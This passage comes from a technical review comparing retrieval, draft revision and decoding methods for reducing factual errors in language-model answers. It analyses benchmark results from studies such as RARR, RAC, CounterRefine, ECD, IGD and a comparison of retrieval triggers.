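Revision can also correct a fact without correcting the claims that depend on it, a weakness that particularly affects multi-hop questions. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, PaLM's answer was that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but did not change the conclusion. Or suppose a draft names Luis Vega as the director of *Northern Quay* and gives his birthplace as Madrid. Because the check questions are based on the draft, they may be about Vega's birthplace. The system could then change the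 director's name to Ana Ruiz but keep Vega's birthplace.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, argue that RARR's questions also miss some claims and cover irrelevant ones. For example, RARR generated a question about Mount Rainier's height from a draft that called it one of the most dangerous volcanoes in the world. Their system, FIDES, splits the draft into atomic facts, replaces pronouns with names and searches for each fact directly.

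FIDES and RARR revised GPT-3.5's drafts on HotpotQA, and a model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supported the final text. FIDES scored 0.617 and RARR 0.519. Editing contributed only 0.009 of FIDES's score, compared with 0.135 of RARR's, so FIDES did better mainly by finding evidence for what the drafts already said. That is useful to a reader who wants sources, but it doesn't show that the answers were more accurate. Searching for a claim word for word also risks the problem RARR had with the peaches.

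### More support or the same text

A reviser could achieve perfect support by throwing the draft away and copying out a document. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how much of the draft survived as well. People judged whether each revision kept the original intent, and a program counted the characters that had changed:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / length of the draft, 0).

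Intent is 1 if the revision fully keeps the draft's purpose and 0 otherwise. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the revision. Changing "Ana Ruiz was born in Madrid" to "Ana Ruiz was born in Cadiz" takes 3 changes in a 27-character draft, so it scores 1 − 3/27, or 89%. A true sentence about another subject would score 0 because it wouldn't keep the draft's purpose.

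They compared RARR with EFEC, a trained editor that Thorne and Vlachos (2021) described in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* and built to correct single claims. Such editors are hard to train because few datasets pair false claims with corrections. Thorne and Vlachos instead blanked out words in claims from FEVER and trained a model to restore them from evidence. In use, one component blanks out the words that seem to make a claim true or false, and another fills the gaps from retrieved text. The best version trained this way corrected 24% of claims with retrieved evidence, while a version trained on actual corrections and given the right evidence corrected 69%.

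Thorne and Vlachos also required a correction to address the original error. "France is in South America" should become "France is in Europe", not "France is a republic", although evidence supports both. On longer drafts, EFEC often failed this kind of requirement. The table compares RARR with the version of EFEC trained on actual corrections, using the same searches for both:

| Drafts | Editor | Sentences supported, before and after | Revisions that kept the intent |
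|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16% |
| | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90% |
| Reasoning for StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6% |
| | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 93% |
| Replies in conversations | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 40% |
| | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 96% |

EFEC always gained more support than RARR, largely by cutting text. One draft named the head of an Indian pay commission and said that the commission began work in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC reduced this to the claim that the commission dated from 2014, while RARR changed only 2016 to 2015. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EFEC, which was trained on single sentences. RARR, by contrast, tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, and some of these are false.

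Revision need not sacrifice this much of either quality. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the Natural Questions drafts by hand until evidence supported everything in them, and the edited drafts still scored 88% for preservation. RARR's edits also raised the accuracy of short answers taken from the Natural Questions drafts by about 5%. On StrategyQA, where the answer depends on correct reasoning in the draft, accuracy fell slightly.

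### The same evidence before or after writing

The closest thing to a direct test of retrieval against draft revision comes from Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*. Their method, Retrieval Augmented Correction, searches once with the user's request, whereas RARR searches for each claim. It then works as follows:

1. The model splits its draft into atomic facts.
2. It compares each fact with the retrieved text and labels it true, false or not mentioned.
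3. It corrects the false facts and keeps the others.
4. It rewrites the draft using the resulting list.

If the model wrote its draft closed-book, RAC skips step 2 and runs every fact through the correction step, because such drafts contain more errors. "RAC without RAG" therefore still involves retrieval, but the model sees the retrieved text only after writing. This makes it possible to give a model the same Wikipedia article before it writes, afterwards or both. The table shows FActScores for biographies, including RARR and a slower method called EVER that searches several times for each sentence:

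| | Draft written closed-book | Draft written with RAG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no revision | 78.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-3.5 with RARR | 79.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with EVER | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with RAC | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o, no revision | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o with RARR | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o with EVER | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o with RAC | 94.7% | 92.9% |

GPT-3.5 scored 93.4% when it read the article first (RAG) and 88.2% when the article was used to correct a finished draft (RAC). GPT-4o did better with RAC, scoring 94.7% against 92.7% with RAG. Adding RAC to RAG made almost no difference for either model. A poor revision method can make a good draft much worse. RARR lowered GPT-3.5's score with RAG by about 8 points. Li and Flanigan compared some of RARR's revisions by hand and found that they lost information and introduced new errors.

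These biographies are an easy case for any method that uses retrieval. The program searched for the person's name plus "Wikipedia" and selected a Wikipedia article, the same source FActScore uses. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a model uses the right document, not how well a system finds it. They also don't measure how many true facts a revision drops.

When Li and Flanigan supplied the exact reference articles, the share of supported facts rose to 97.6% for GPT-3.5 with RAG, but reached only 88.4% for RAC on closed-book drafts. Correcting a bad draft seems to be harder for GPT-3.5 than writing a good one from the same article. The rewriting can also be clumsy. A corrected biography of the actress Sara Paxton says that she did not release a debut album and that the passage does not mention her work for animal welfare.

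Checking a draft can introduce errors as well as miss them. When Llama 2 7B Chat corrected every fact in drafts written with RAG, the score fell from 90.2% to 81.4%. Labelling the facts first avoided this drop. On closed-book drafts, correcting every fact raised the score from 48.7% to 79.8%, but labelling first raised it only to 50.4%, presumably because the model missed most of its errors.

Li and Flanigan also report a FActScore of 39% for DoLa. That is far below the 79.8% for RAC with Llama 2 7B Chat, but DoLa was used with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which lacks the chat version's additional training. The chat version scored 48.7% without any correction. Their results include no score for the base version with ordinary decoding, so we cannot tell whether DoLa improved it. A fair comparison would apply DoLa and RAC to the same model.

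Other tests do not settle which order is better. On 100 questions from LongFact, which asks for long answers on many topics, GPT-4o scored 71.9% alone, 73.6% with RAC and 82.9% with RAG, but the margins of error were wide. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did better with RAG, while three smaller open models did better with RAC. The TruthfulQA scores come from automatic comparison with reference answers, which is a rough measure of truth.

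### Searching with the draft answer

For short answers, there is usually only one claim to check. Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, argue that many errors in RAG happen because the model settles on a plausible answer before it has looked for evidence against it. Their method treats the first answer as a guess to test:

1. It searches with the question, reads up to five snippets and drafts a short answer.
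2. It searches again with the question alone and with the question plus the draft answer. If the question asks for a person, place, date or number, it also searches for the draft answer alone.
3. A model reads all the snippets and decides whether to keep or revise the answer. To revise, it has to quote a snippet as evidence.
4. A program with fixed rules rejects unsuitable revisions. A new date, for instance, must share at least a year, month or number with the quoted snippet.

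One question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The draft answer was Collin Roesler. The second round of searches found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud, and the system changed its answer.

On all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, CounterRefine raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. The baseline was RAG with the same model and search engine. In the Claude run, the second pass corrected 180 answers and made only 8 correct ones wrong. The share of unanswered questions stayed at 1.2%, so this improvement did not come from declining more questions. However, the 180 corrections covered only about 11% of the answers that were not already correct.

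Most of the correct answers that the system made wrong involved evidence about a closely related fact. The system correctly answered that Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, India's president, had appointed a chief justice in 1977. It then found a snippet about the government behind the appointment and changed the answer to Indira Gandhi, the prime minister. It also changed the year of the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding from 1999 to 2000 because of an unreliable timeline. The fixed rules could not prevent these errors because they check whether an answer matches the quoted snippet, not whether the snippet answers the question.

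A search query that includes the draft answer may find pages that repeat the draft's mistake, as in RARR's peach example. CounterRefine reduces this risk by also searching with the original question, but this makes it harder to tell which search helped. The baseline made one search and read at most five snippets, while CounterRefine made three or four searches and collected up to 20 snippets. With FreshPrompt, giving GPT-4 more search results was enough to improve its answers considerably.

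Huang and Deng tested whether using the draft answer in the search query helps, on 300 HotpotQA questions. The full method, which does this, raised exact match from 70% to 76% with Claude and from 68% to 71.7% with GPT-5. A second pass that searched with only the original question achieved the same scores. Simply asking the model to reconsider reached 74.7% and 72%. On these questions, the benefit came from revisiting the answer, and using the draft in the query added nothing.

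This is not a decisive test of the idea, because each HotpotQA question in this setting comes with its own ten paragraphs and the first pass could already keep all ten, so a better query could find little or nothing new. SimpleQA, where the system searches the open web, would be a much better test, but Huang and Deng did not run the control there. The gains of 4 and 5.8 points are therefore good evidence for a second round of searching and checking, but not for putting the draft answer in the query.

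## Whether errors come from missing evidence or from evidence the model does not use

Suppose a system with retrieval wrongly answers that Ana Ruiz, the director of *Northern Quay*, was born in Madrid. If the search never found her biography, only a better search can help. If the biography was in the prompt, changing the decoding or checking the draft might help, but more searching probably won't. Advocates of retrieval think errors typically come from missing evidence, while advocates of inference-time correction think they typically come from evidence the model did not use, so it matters how common each cause is.

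### A count of 35,000 sub-questions

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, come down firmly on the side of unused evidence. They split 3,000 HotpotQA questions into 24,039 sub-questions and 1,500 medical questions into 11,007. For each sub-question, a program retrieved the five most similar chunks of text. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B then answered in three modes:

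- evidence only, where the model has to reply "NO_ANSWER" if the chunks do not clearly support an answer;
- evidence plus memory, where it may use both;
- memory only, without any chunks.

Comparing the three modes puts each sub-question into one of five classes:

| Class | What defines it | HotpotQA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | The search finds nothing relevant, and evidence-only mode gives no answer | 5.8% | 7.0% |
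| Misaligned | The chunks are on topic but contradict the answer or do not support it | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Overridden | The chunks count as relevant, evidence-only mode fails, and a mode that can use memory succeeds | 42.3% | 28.4% |
| Helpful | Memory-only mode fails and evidence-only mode succeeds | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| Robust | All three modes succeed | 13.6% | 19.0% |

Because the overridden class is four to seven times as large as the failed-retrieval class, Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models usually have the evidence they need but do not use it. They find further support in HotpotQA. As its questions got harder, the failed-retrieval class stayed at about 6% and the overridden class at 40% to 43%, while the helpful class shrank to about 35%.

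### Overridden evidence or a rescued answer

Classing a sub-question as overridden does not show that the model failed to use good evidence. Suppose the chunks describe Ana Ruiz's films but not her birth, and the model has correctly memorised that she was born in Cadiz. It rightly gives no answer in evidence-only mode, and answers Cadiz when it can use its memory. The sub-question then counts as overridden, although the chunks contained no birthplace and the user got the right answer.

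In the study's worked example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. In evidence-only mode, the answer to both sub-questions was "NO_ANSWER", while memory supplied the correct name, Billy Vessels. The chunks counted as relevant because their similarity scores were high, at 0.82 and 0.77. But a separate model that rates how well a chunk supports an answer, from −1 to 1, gave the best chunks only 0.00 and 0.103. It seems that the search failed and memory made up for it.

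The overridden-evidence class can also contain errors in which the evidence overrides the model's memory. One HotpotQA question asks about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory, gave no answer from the evidence alone, and answered "Bosnian" when it could use both. That pattern meets the definition of overridden evidence, but the chunks seem to have displaced a correct memory.

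Forcing the three models to rely on retrieved evidence made their answers worse on both datasets. On hard HotpotQA questions, for example, Gemini had a token F1 of 0.47 with evidence only, 0.52 with memory only and 0.58 with both. If models often ignored good evidence, forcing them to rely on it should have improved their answers. Some of the loss may come from models declining too readily when the evidence contains the answer, which would be a failure to use evidence. Comparing the three modes cannot separate this from loss caused by retrieved chunks that lack the answer.

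The figures for failed retrieval are doubtful too. All three models used the same sub-questions and the same retriever, so the failed-retrieval class should be about the same size for each if it measures the search. On the medical questions it was 20.6% for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama. The HotpotQA searches were also unusually easy, because Elchafei and colleagues wrote the sub-questions from the dataset's supporting sentences, which name the bridge entity. For example, the sub-question "What is Larry Charles's nationality?" already names the director, so the search does not have to find out who directed the film. Naive RAG, which searches with the original question, would probably miss far more than 5.8%.

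The helpful class is the easiest to interpret. It contains the sub-questions, about 38% in both datasets, that the model failed to answer correctly from memory but answered correctly from the retrieved text alone. This is good evidence that the model lacked the knowledge and that retrieval is the remedy.

### Checking whether the passages contain an answer

Reading the passages is a more direct way to separate the causes. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ruiz's mother was born in Cadiz" is not sufficient for a question about Ruiz's own birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if another passage says that she and all her children were born in the same city. This test does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can also use it while running.

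Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro do the rating. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Checking only whether the passages contained the reference answer matched the labels on 81%.

By this measure, missing evidence is common. The context was insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled MuSiQue questions, even though that dataset supplies 20 passages with every question. Models also sometimes fail to use the evidence they have. With sufficient context, the tested models still gave some wrong answers, and they usually did so more often than they declined to answer. Some of these errors came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. In others, the passage disagreed with the reference answer.

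With insufficient context, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attributed most of these correct answers to facts the models already knew. Others came from questions with only two possible answers, or from questions where the passage supplied one step of the reasoning and the model's memory supplied the other. The facet-level study counts such correct answers as overridden evidence. Declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose them, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, by withholding wrong answers rather than correcting them.

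Retrieval also made models decline questions less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

The main limit of the test is that a sufficient passage can be false. For example, a page that wrongly says Ruiz was born in Seville is sufficient for the question about her birthplace, but a model that answers Seville has used the evidence and is still wrong.

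### Blending the passage with memory

When a passage and the model's memory disagree, a decoder can shift weight from one to the other. (Models can also disagree with themselves, as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes, by answering differently worded versions of a question differently.) Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that several of these decoders amount to different settings of one number, τ:

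score = (1 − τ) · log p(without the passage) + τ · log p(with the passage).

Setting τ to 0 gives the closed-book answer, and setting it to 1 gives plain RAG. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which amplifies the passage's effect on the answer, uses values above 1.

In the earlier CAD example, Madrid scored higher than Cadiz both with and without the passage, so it also scores higher in any blend of the two. A decoder that keeps τ between 0 and 1 therefore cannot correct this kind of error. It can help when a bad passage makes the model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly.

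Evidence-guided contrastive decoding, from Sui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ECD*, is a blend of this kind. At each token it estimates the model's uncertainty u with and without the passage, and sets

τ = u(without) / (u(without) + u(with)).

If the uncertainty is 0.3 without the passage and 0.1 with it, τ is 0.75. The uncertainty estimate depends on how evenly the probability is spread over the top 25 tokens and on how large their logits are. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 give the same probabilities as 82, 80 and 77, but ECD treats the larger ones as stronger evidence. That premise is debatable, because standard next-token training rewards the right probabilities, which do not change if every logit rises by the same amount.

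Sui and colleagues tested ECD with Llama 3 8B and one passage per question. The passage was the top search result, a correct one from the dataset, or the tenth search result, which stood in for an irrelevant one. The table shows exact match:

| Passage in the prompt | Decoding | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 61.6% | 36.5% | 35.9% |
| Top search result | Ordinary | 62.5% | 45.2% | 41.3% |
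| | ECD | 67.9% | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Correct | Ordinary | 84.3% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| | ECD | 85.4% | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Irrelevant | Ordinary | 37.6% | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| | ECD | 62.3% | 45.2% | 40.8% |

ECD made almost no difference when the passage was correct, but when the passage was irrelevant, it added 15 to 25 points and brought the model back to its closed-book score or above. So ECD mostly protects the model from bad search results, as we would expect from a blend.

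The same table allows a rough comparison of the two remedies. Using ECD on the top search result added about 4 to 6 points over plain RAG. Replacing that result with the correct passage, without changing the decoding, added 10 to 22 points. In this setting, better search could raise scores much more than better decoding, although a system that retrieved more than one passage would have started closer to the scores obtained with the correct passage.

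### Getting more out of a correct passage

*LFD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models underuse evidence, because its prompts always included the correct passages. In one case, a passage said that the Battle of San Jacinto, which lasted 18 minutes, was decisive in the Texas Revolution. When asked which battle won the Texans their independence, Llama 2 7B answered "18 minutes".

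The researchers who developed layer fused decoding deleted the answer from retrieved passages and measured how much each layer's output changed. In Llama 2 7B, the effect was strongest in the middle layers and weakened somewhat in the last few, where they believe knowledge stored in the model's parameters takes over. The method therefore finds a layer in the second half of the model where stored knowledge seems to change the prediction least, and adds that layer's log-probabilities to the final layer's after discarding unlikely tokens. DoLa does nearly the opposite by subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's.

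The gains over ordinary decoding were small for the strongest model they tested:

| Correct passages in the prompt | Ordinary decoding | Layer fused decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Natural Questions | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.1% | 42.9% |

Even when given the right passages, Qwen3 8B failed more than a quarter of the Natural Questions and more than a third of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Layer fused decoding removed only 1% to 8% of Qwen3's errors on these three datasets, net of new ones, although many advocates of decoding-time correction would cite such failures in its favour. The method's large gain for DeepSeek 7B is less impressive than it looks, since just adding 12 irrelevant documents to the prompt raised the same score to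 36.2%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, train a second copy of the model to prefer the documents over its own closed-book answer. In their system, GuarantRAG, the original model answers from memory and the trained copy answers from the documents. As the original model writes the final answer, GuarantRAG adds a vector for the most relevant piece of the document-based answer to that model's internal activations.

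With Qwen3 14B, GuarantRAG scored 12.1 points higher than plain RAG on an average of five measures of correctness and similarity to the reference, and it reduced the rate of unsupported claims from 34.7% to 18.4%. Much of the improvement comes from training. On HotpotQA, plain RAG scored 34.5% exact match. The decoding step alone raised this to 37.1%, training alone to 38.2%, and both together to 40.7%. The 2.6-point gain from decoding alone is the fairest figure to compare with methods that do not change the model's weights.

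Zhao and colleagues report that 67.3% of plain RAG answers to 500 questions failed to integrate the retrieved text. That figure includes answers that inserted a fact clumsily as well as those that left it out, so it is not a rate of factual errors.

### Letting the user choose the source

Intent-guided decoding (IGD), from Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, takes account of what the user wants. An employee who asks about a company handbook wants the handbook's answer, while somebody checking a fact wants the true one. IGD makes three predictions for each token. One comes from the ordinary RAG prompt, one from a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, and one from closed-book prompts. It then computes

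p(final) ∝ p(ordinary) · (p(passage) / p(memory))^λ.

A positive λ favours the passage and a negative λ favours memory. When the passage and memory agree, IGD leaves the ordinary prediction nearly unchanged. When they conflict, the sign of λ depends on the user's instruction and on how concentrated each prediction is. An instruction to follow the passage sets the initial preference for the passage at 90%, and an instruction to find the truth sets it at 30%. With the truth instruction, the prediction from the passage must be about 2.3 times as confident as the one from memory, by IGD's measure, before the decoder favours the passage. A separate filter replaces the whole answer with the one from memory if several closed-book attempts agree and the model strongly prefers the answer from memory.

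The table gives results for Qwen3 32B when the prompt asked for the truth and warned that the passage might be misleading. Plain RAG received the same warning:

| | Closed-book | Plain RAG | IGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct passage* | | | |
| Natural Questions | 35.4% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| SQuAD | 32.4% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| *Misleading passage* | | | |
| ConflictBank | 56.4% | 15.0% | 50.2% |
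| NQ-Swap | 70.0% | 27.0% | 71.5% |
| CounterFact | 84.6% | 10.0% | 75.4% |

Across five models, IGD gained 13 to 65 points over plain RAG when the passage was misleading and lost 0.6 to 7.2 points when it was correct. Which method scores higher overall therefore depends on how often passages are misleading. On the averages for Qwen3 32B, IGD scores higher if more than about 5% of passages are misleading. For the other four models, the threshold is between 9% and 15%.

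These thresholds are probably too favourable to IGD. The models could already answer most of the questions in the misleading sets without retrieved documents, as the closed-book column shows for Qwen3 32B. People often search for answers the model cannot give from memory, and in those cases it has no correct answer to use in place of the misleading evidence.

Retrieved passages can also contradict each other. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) weight each document by whether it seems sufficient to answer the question and by how confident the model's prediction is when it uses that document. They report that their method had the best average results of the decoders they compared.

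### Confidence is not correctness

All these decoders need a way to decide whether to favour the passage or the model's memory, and neither is known in advance to be correct. As the CAD example showed, a formula that uses only the probabilities can treat a true passage and a false one alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the date of the page, the reliability of its publisher or a second independent source.

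Confidence can still be a useful clue on average. Jiang, Wu and colleagues compare the model's highest token probability with and without the passage. Their method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), sets τ above 1 if the passage raises this probability, and at or below 1 otherwise. How far τ is from 1 depends on how strongly the two predictions differ. They found that comparing confidence separated good passages from misleading ones clearly better than checking whether the most likely token had changed, which was barely better than chance.

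But ARR would fail on the example above, where the correct passage lowered the top probability from 80% to 50%. The passage made the model less confident in Madrid without making it confident in Cadiz. Because confidence fell, ARR would favour the model's memory over the passage and push the answer further towards Madrid.

Directly adjusting the parts of the model that draw on the passage or on memory may not be more reliable. *Memory vs. Context?* describes earlier work which found that attention heads that favour one source can switch to favouring the other when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

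### Three passages for one question

The best way to separate the causes is to extend the passage swap that Huang suggests, by also asking the question without any passage. The answers then point to different faults:

| No passage | Correct passage | Misleading passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Either | The model lacked the fact, and search can supply it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | The model does not use the evidence, or misreads it |
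| Right | Right | Wrong | The model trusts passages too readily |
| Right | Right | Right | The model knows the fact and resists bad evidence |
| Right | Wrong | Either | Even a good passage disrupts the answer |

Jiang, Wu and colleagues come closest to running this test. Their TriState-Bench contains 6,471 facts, each with three wordings of the question, a correct passage and a copy of that passage with a wrong name in place of the answer. They first test each model closed-book. A fact counts as known if the model answers all three wordings correctly and as unknown if it misses all three, and they leave out the rest. They then sample 400 cases for each of three conditions. The table shows exact match for two of the four models:

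| | Unknown fact, correct passage | Known fact, misleading passage | Known fact, correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain RAG | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAD | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain RAG | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAD | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARR | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

When the models could not answer a question on their own, plain RAG with a correct passage usually produced the right answer, and did so about 90% of the time for Qwen2.5. The remaining failures give an upper limit on how often the models left evidence unused, because exact match also rejects correct answers that contain extra words. This strict scoring explains much of CAD's poor performance. At strong CAD settings, Llama 3 continued past the answer and copied from the passage, while Qwen2.5 stopped early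 and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland".

The results in the middle column are hard to reconcile with the idea that models habitually override what they retrieve. When a passage gave the capital of France as Lyon, all four models answered Lyon, although each answered Paris without the passage. Jin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B also tends to follow misleading passages, even though it had the largest overridden class in the facet-level study. On CounterFact, such passages cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 30.2%, despite the warning in the prompt. ARR helped considerably, but the models still abandoned most of their originally correct answers.

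The doctored passages in TriState-Bench state a wrong answer plainly, while real search results are often vaguer and easier to ignore. The benchmark also uses short questions and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and it leaves out cases where both the model's memory and the passage are wrong. To diagnose a working system, one would add a fourth run with the passages its own search returns.

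## What single-hop and multi-hop benchmarks show

Most benchmark scores come from systems that read whatever their own search returns, so each score mixes failures of search with failures of reading. The scores can still show which questions each remedy suits, provided that the model, the search method and the questions stay the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept all three fixed in their comparison of 35 methods, which used Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 search over Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six sets. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer:

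| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Always retrieve | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 |
| Best uncertainty trigger | 51.2 | 31.8 | 66.2 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 10.4 |
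| Ideal trigger | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 |

"Always retrieve" is naive RAG. FLARE searches when a drafted sentence contains an improbable token, DRAGIN when an uncertain token also influences later ones, and IRCoT after each sentence of reasoning. With an uncertainty trigger, the model first answers closed-book, and the program searches only if a measure of the model's uncertainty is high. The uncertainty-trigger row shows the best result from 27 such measures on each dataset, which somewhat overstates its performance. The ideal trigger searches exactly when the closed-book answer is wrong, which no real system can determine.

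The scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, or 1 to 1.5 on MuSiQue, so a lead of a point or two means little anywhere in the table.

### What one search repairs and what it spoils

The ideal trigger's score counts every question that the model gets right either from memory or after one search. Subtracting the closed-book score from it leaves the questions that retrieval repaired. Subtracting the score for always retrieving leaves the questions that retrieval spoiled, where the model was right until it read the passages. In percentages of all questions, the results are:

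| | Repaired | Spoiled | Net effect | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 16.2 | 11.2 | +5.0 | 39.2 |
| SQuAD | 18.4 | 4.8 | +13.6 | 64.0 |
| TriviaQA | 10.0 | 12.6 | −2.6 | 26.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.2 | 12.6 | +5.6 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 17.4 | 5.0 | +12.4 | 54.0 |
| MuSiQue | 5.8 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 83.6 |

Some of the answers that retrieval appears to correct or spoil change only by chance. When a question has two possible answers, a model can easily guess right without the retrieved passages and wrong with them.

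A single search helps most on SQuAD. People wrote each question with one paragraph in front of them, so the questions tend to repeat the paragraph's words and ask for details that a small model has not memorised. Keyword search suits such questions. Even so, 64% of the questions are still answered incorrectly, probably in part because some make little sense without their paragraph. A question like "How many people attended the ceremony?" would match thousands of passages.

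IRCoT scores 4.4 points below naive RAG on SQuAD. After the first search, its queries are sentences of the model's own reasoning, and a model that knows 17.6% of the answers will often put a wrong guess into them. The original question was probably the better query. (The prompts may also have contributed, because IRCoT ran with those of its original design.)

On TriviaQA, by contrast, retrieval lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The model already answers 63.6% of these quiz-style questions correctly from memory, so retrieval has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. The net loss is only 13 questions and could be chance. But retrieval corrected 50 answers and spoiled 63, so it changed many more answers than the small difference suggests.

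The gain of 12.4 points on HotpotQA came from a single search, although multi-hop questions should need more than one. Crowd workers wrote these questions from a known pair of paragraphs, and the wording often gives a keyword search something to match in at least one of them. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti compared search methods on about 90,000 HotpotQA questions, using a ranking score that reaches 1 when all the supporting paragraphs come first. BM25, a keyword method, scored 0.36, and three embedding methods scored 0.24 to 0.29. IRCoT's repeated searches added only 2.8 points to naive RAG on HotpotQA.

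On 2WikiMultiHopQA, IRCoT raised the score from 37.4% to 45.4%. Many of these questions, like the one about the distributor of *La La Land*, leave out the name needed for the second search. IRCoT and DRAGIN both write new queries partway through, and DRAGIN gained about as much. The uncertainty triggers search only with the original question, and the best of them beat naive RAG by one point.

MuSiQue questions chain together up to four steps and block many shortcuts. Finding a passage about one step still leaves the model to guess the others, so a single search corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. *NeocorRAG* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that BM25's top five results contained 74.8% of the needed passages for HotpotQA, 65.3% for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 43.5% for MuSiQue. Searching repeatedly helps a little, but IRCoT, which does this, still answers only 13.8% of MuSiQue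 questions correctly.

### How much a perfect trigger would add

A system that skipped the search whenever retrieval would turn a right answer into a wrong one would gain 11.2 points over naive RAG on Natural Questions and 12.6 on TriviaQA. The best real trigger gained 1.6 points on Natural Questions and 5.2 on TriviaQA, where it searched for only 28% of the questions. On SQuAD and the multi-hop sets, the best triggers searched for 96% to 99% of the questions, so they were almost the same as naive RAG.

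Perfectly timed retrieval would help much less with hard questions. On MuSiQue, even the ideal trigger scores only 16.4%, because the model fails the other questions both from memory and after a search. Those questions need better queries, passages or reading. Methods such as IRCoT could score higher than the ideal trigger because they can find passages that a search with the original question would miss.

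The benchmarks may also exaggerate how much a trigger can improve answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested 1,659 factual questions that people had put to a commercial system, using passages from the web. Raters scored each answer's usefulness as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.442 without retrieval, 0.736 with retrieval for every question and 0.743 with an ideal trigger. The ideal trigger would have avoided about half of the searches but hardly improved the answers. Usefulness is a looser standard than correctness, and raters may have rewarded the extra detail that passages provide. Still, the result suggests that poor passages caused many of the spoiled benchmark answers, and that better search would prevent them without a trigger.

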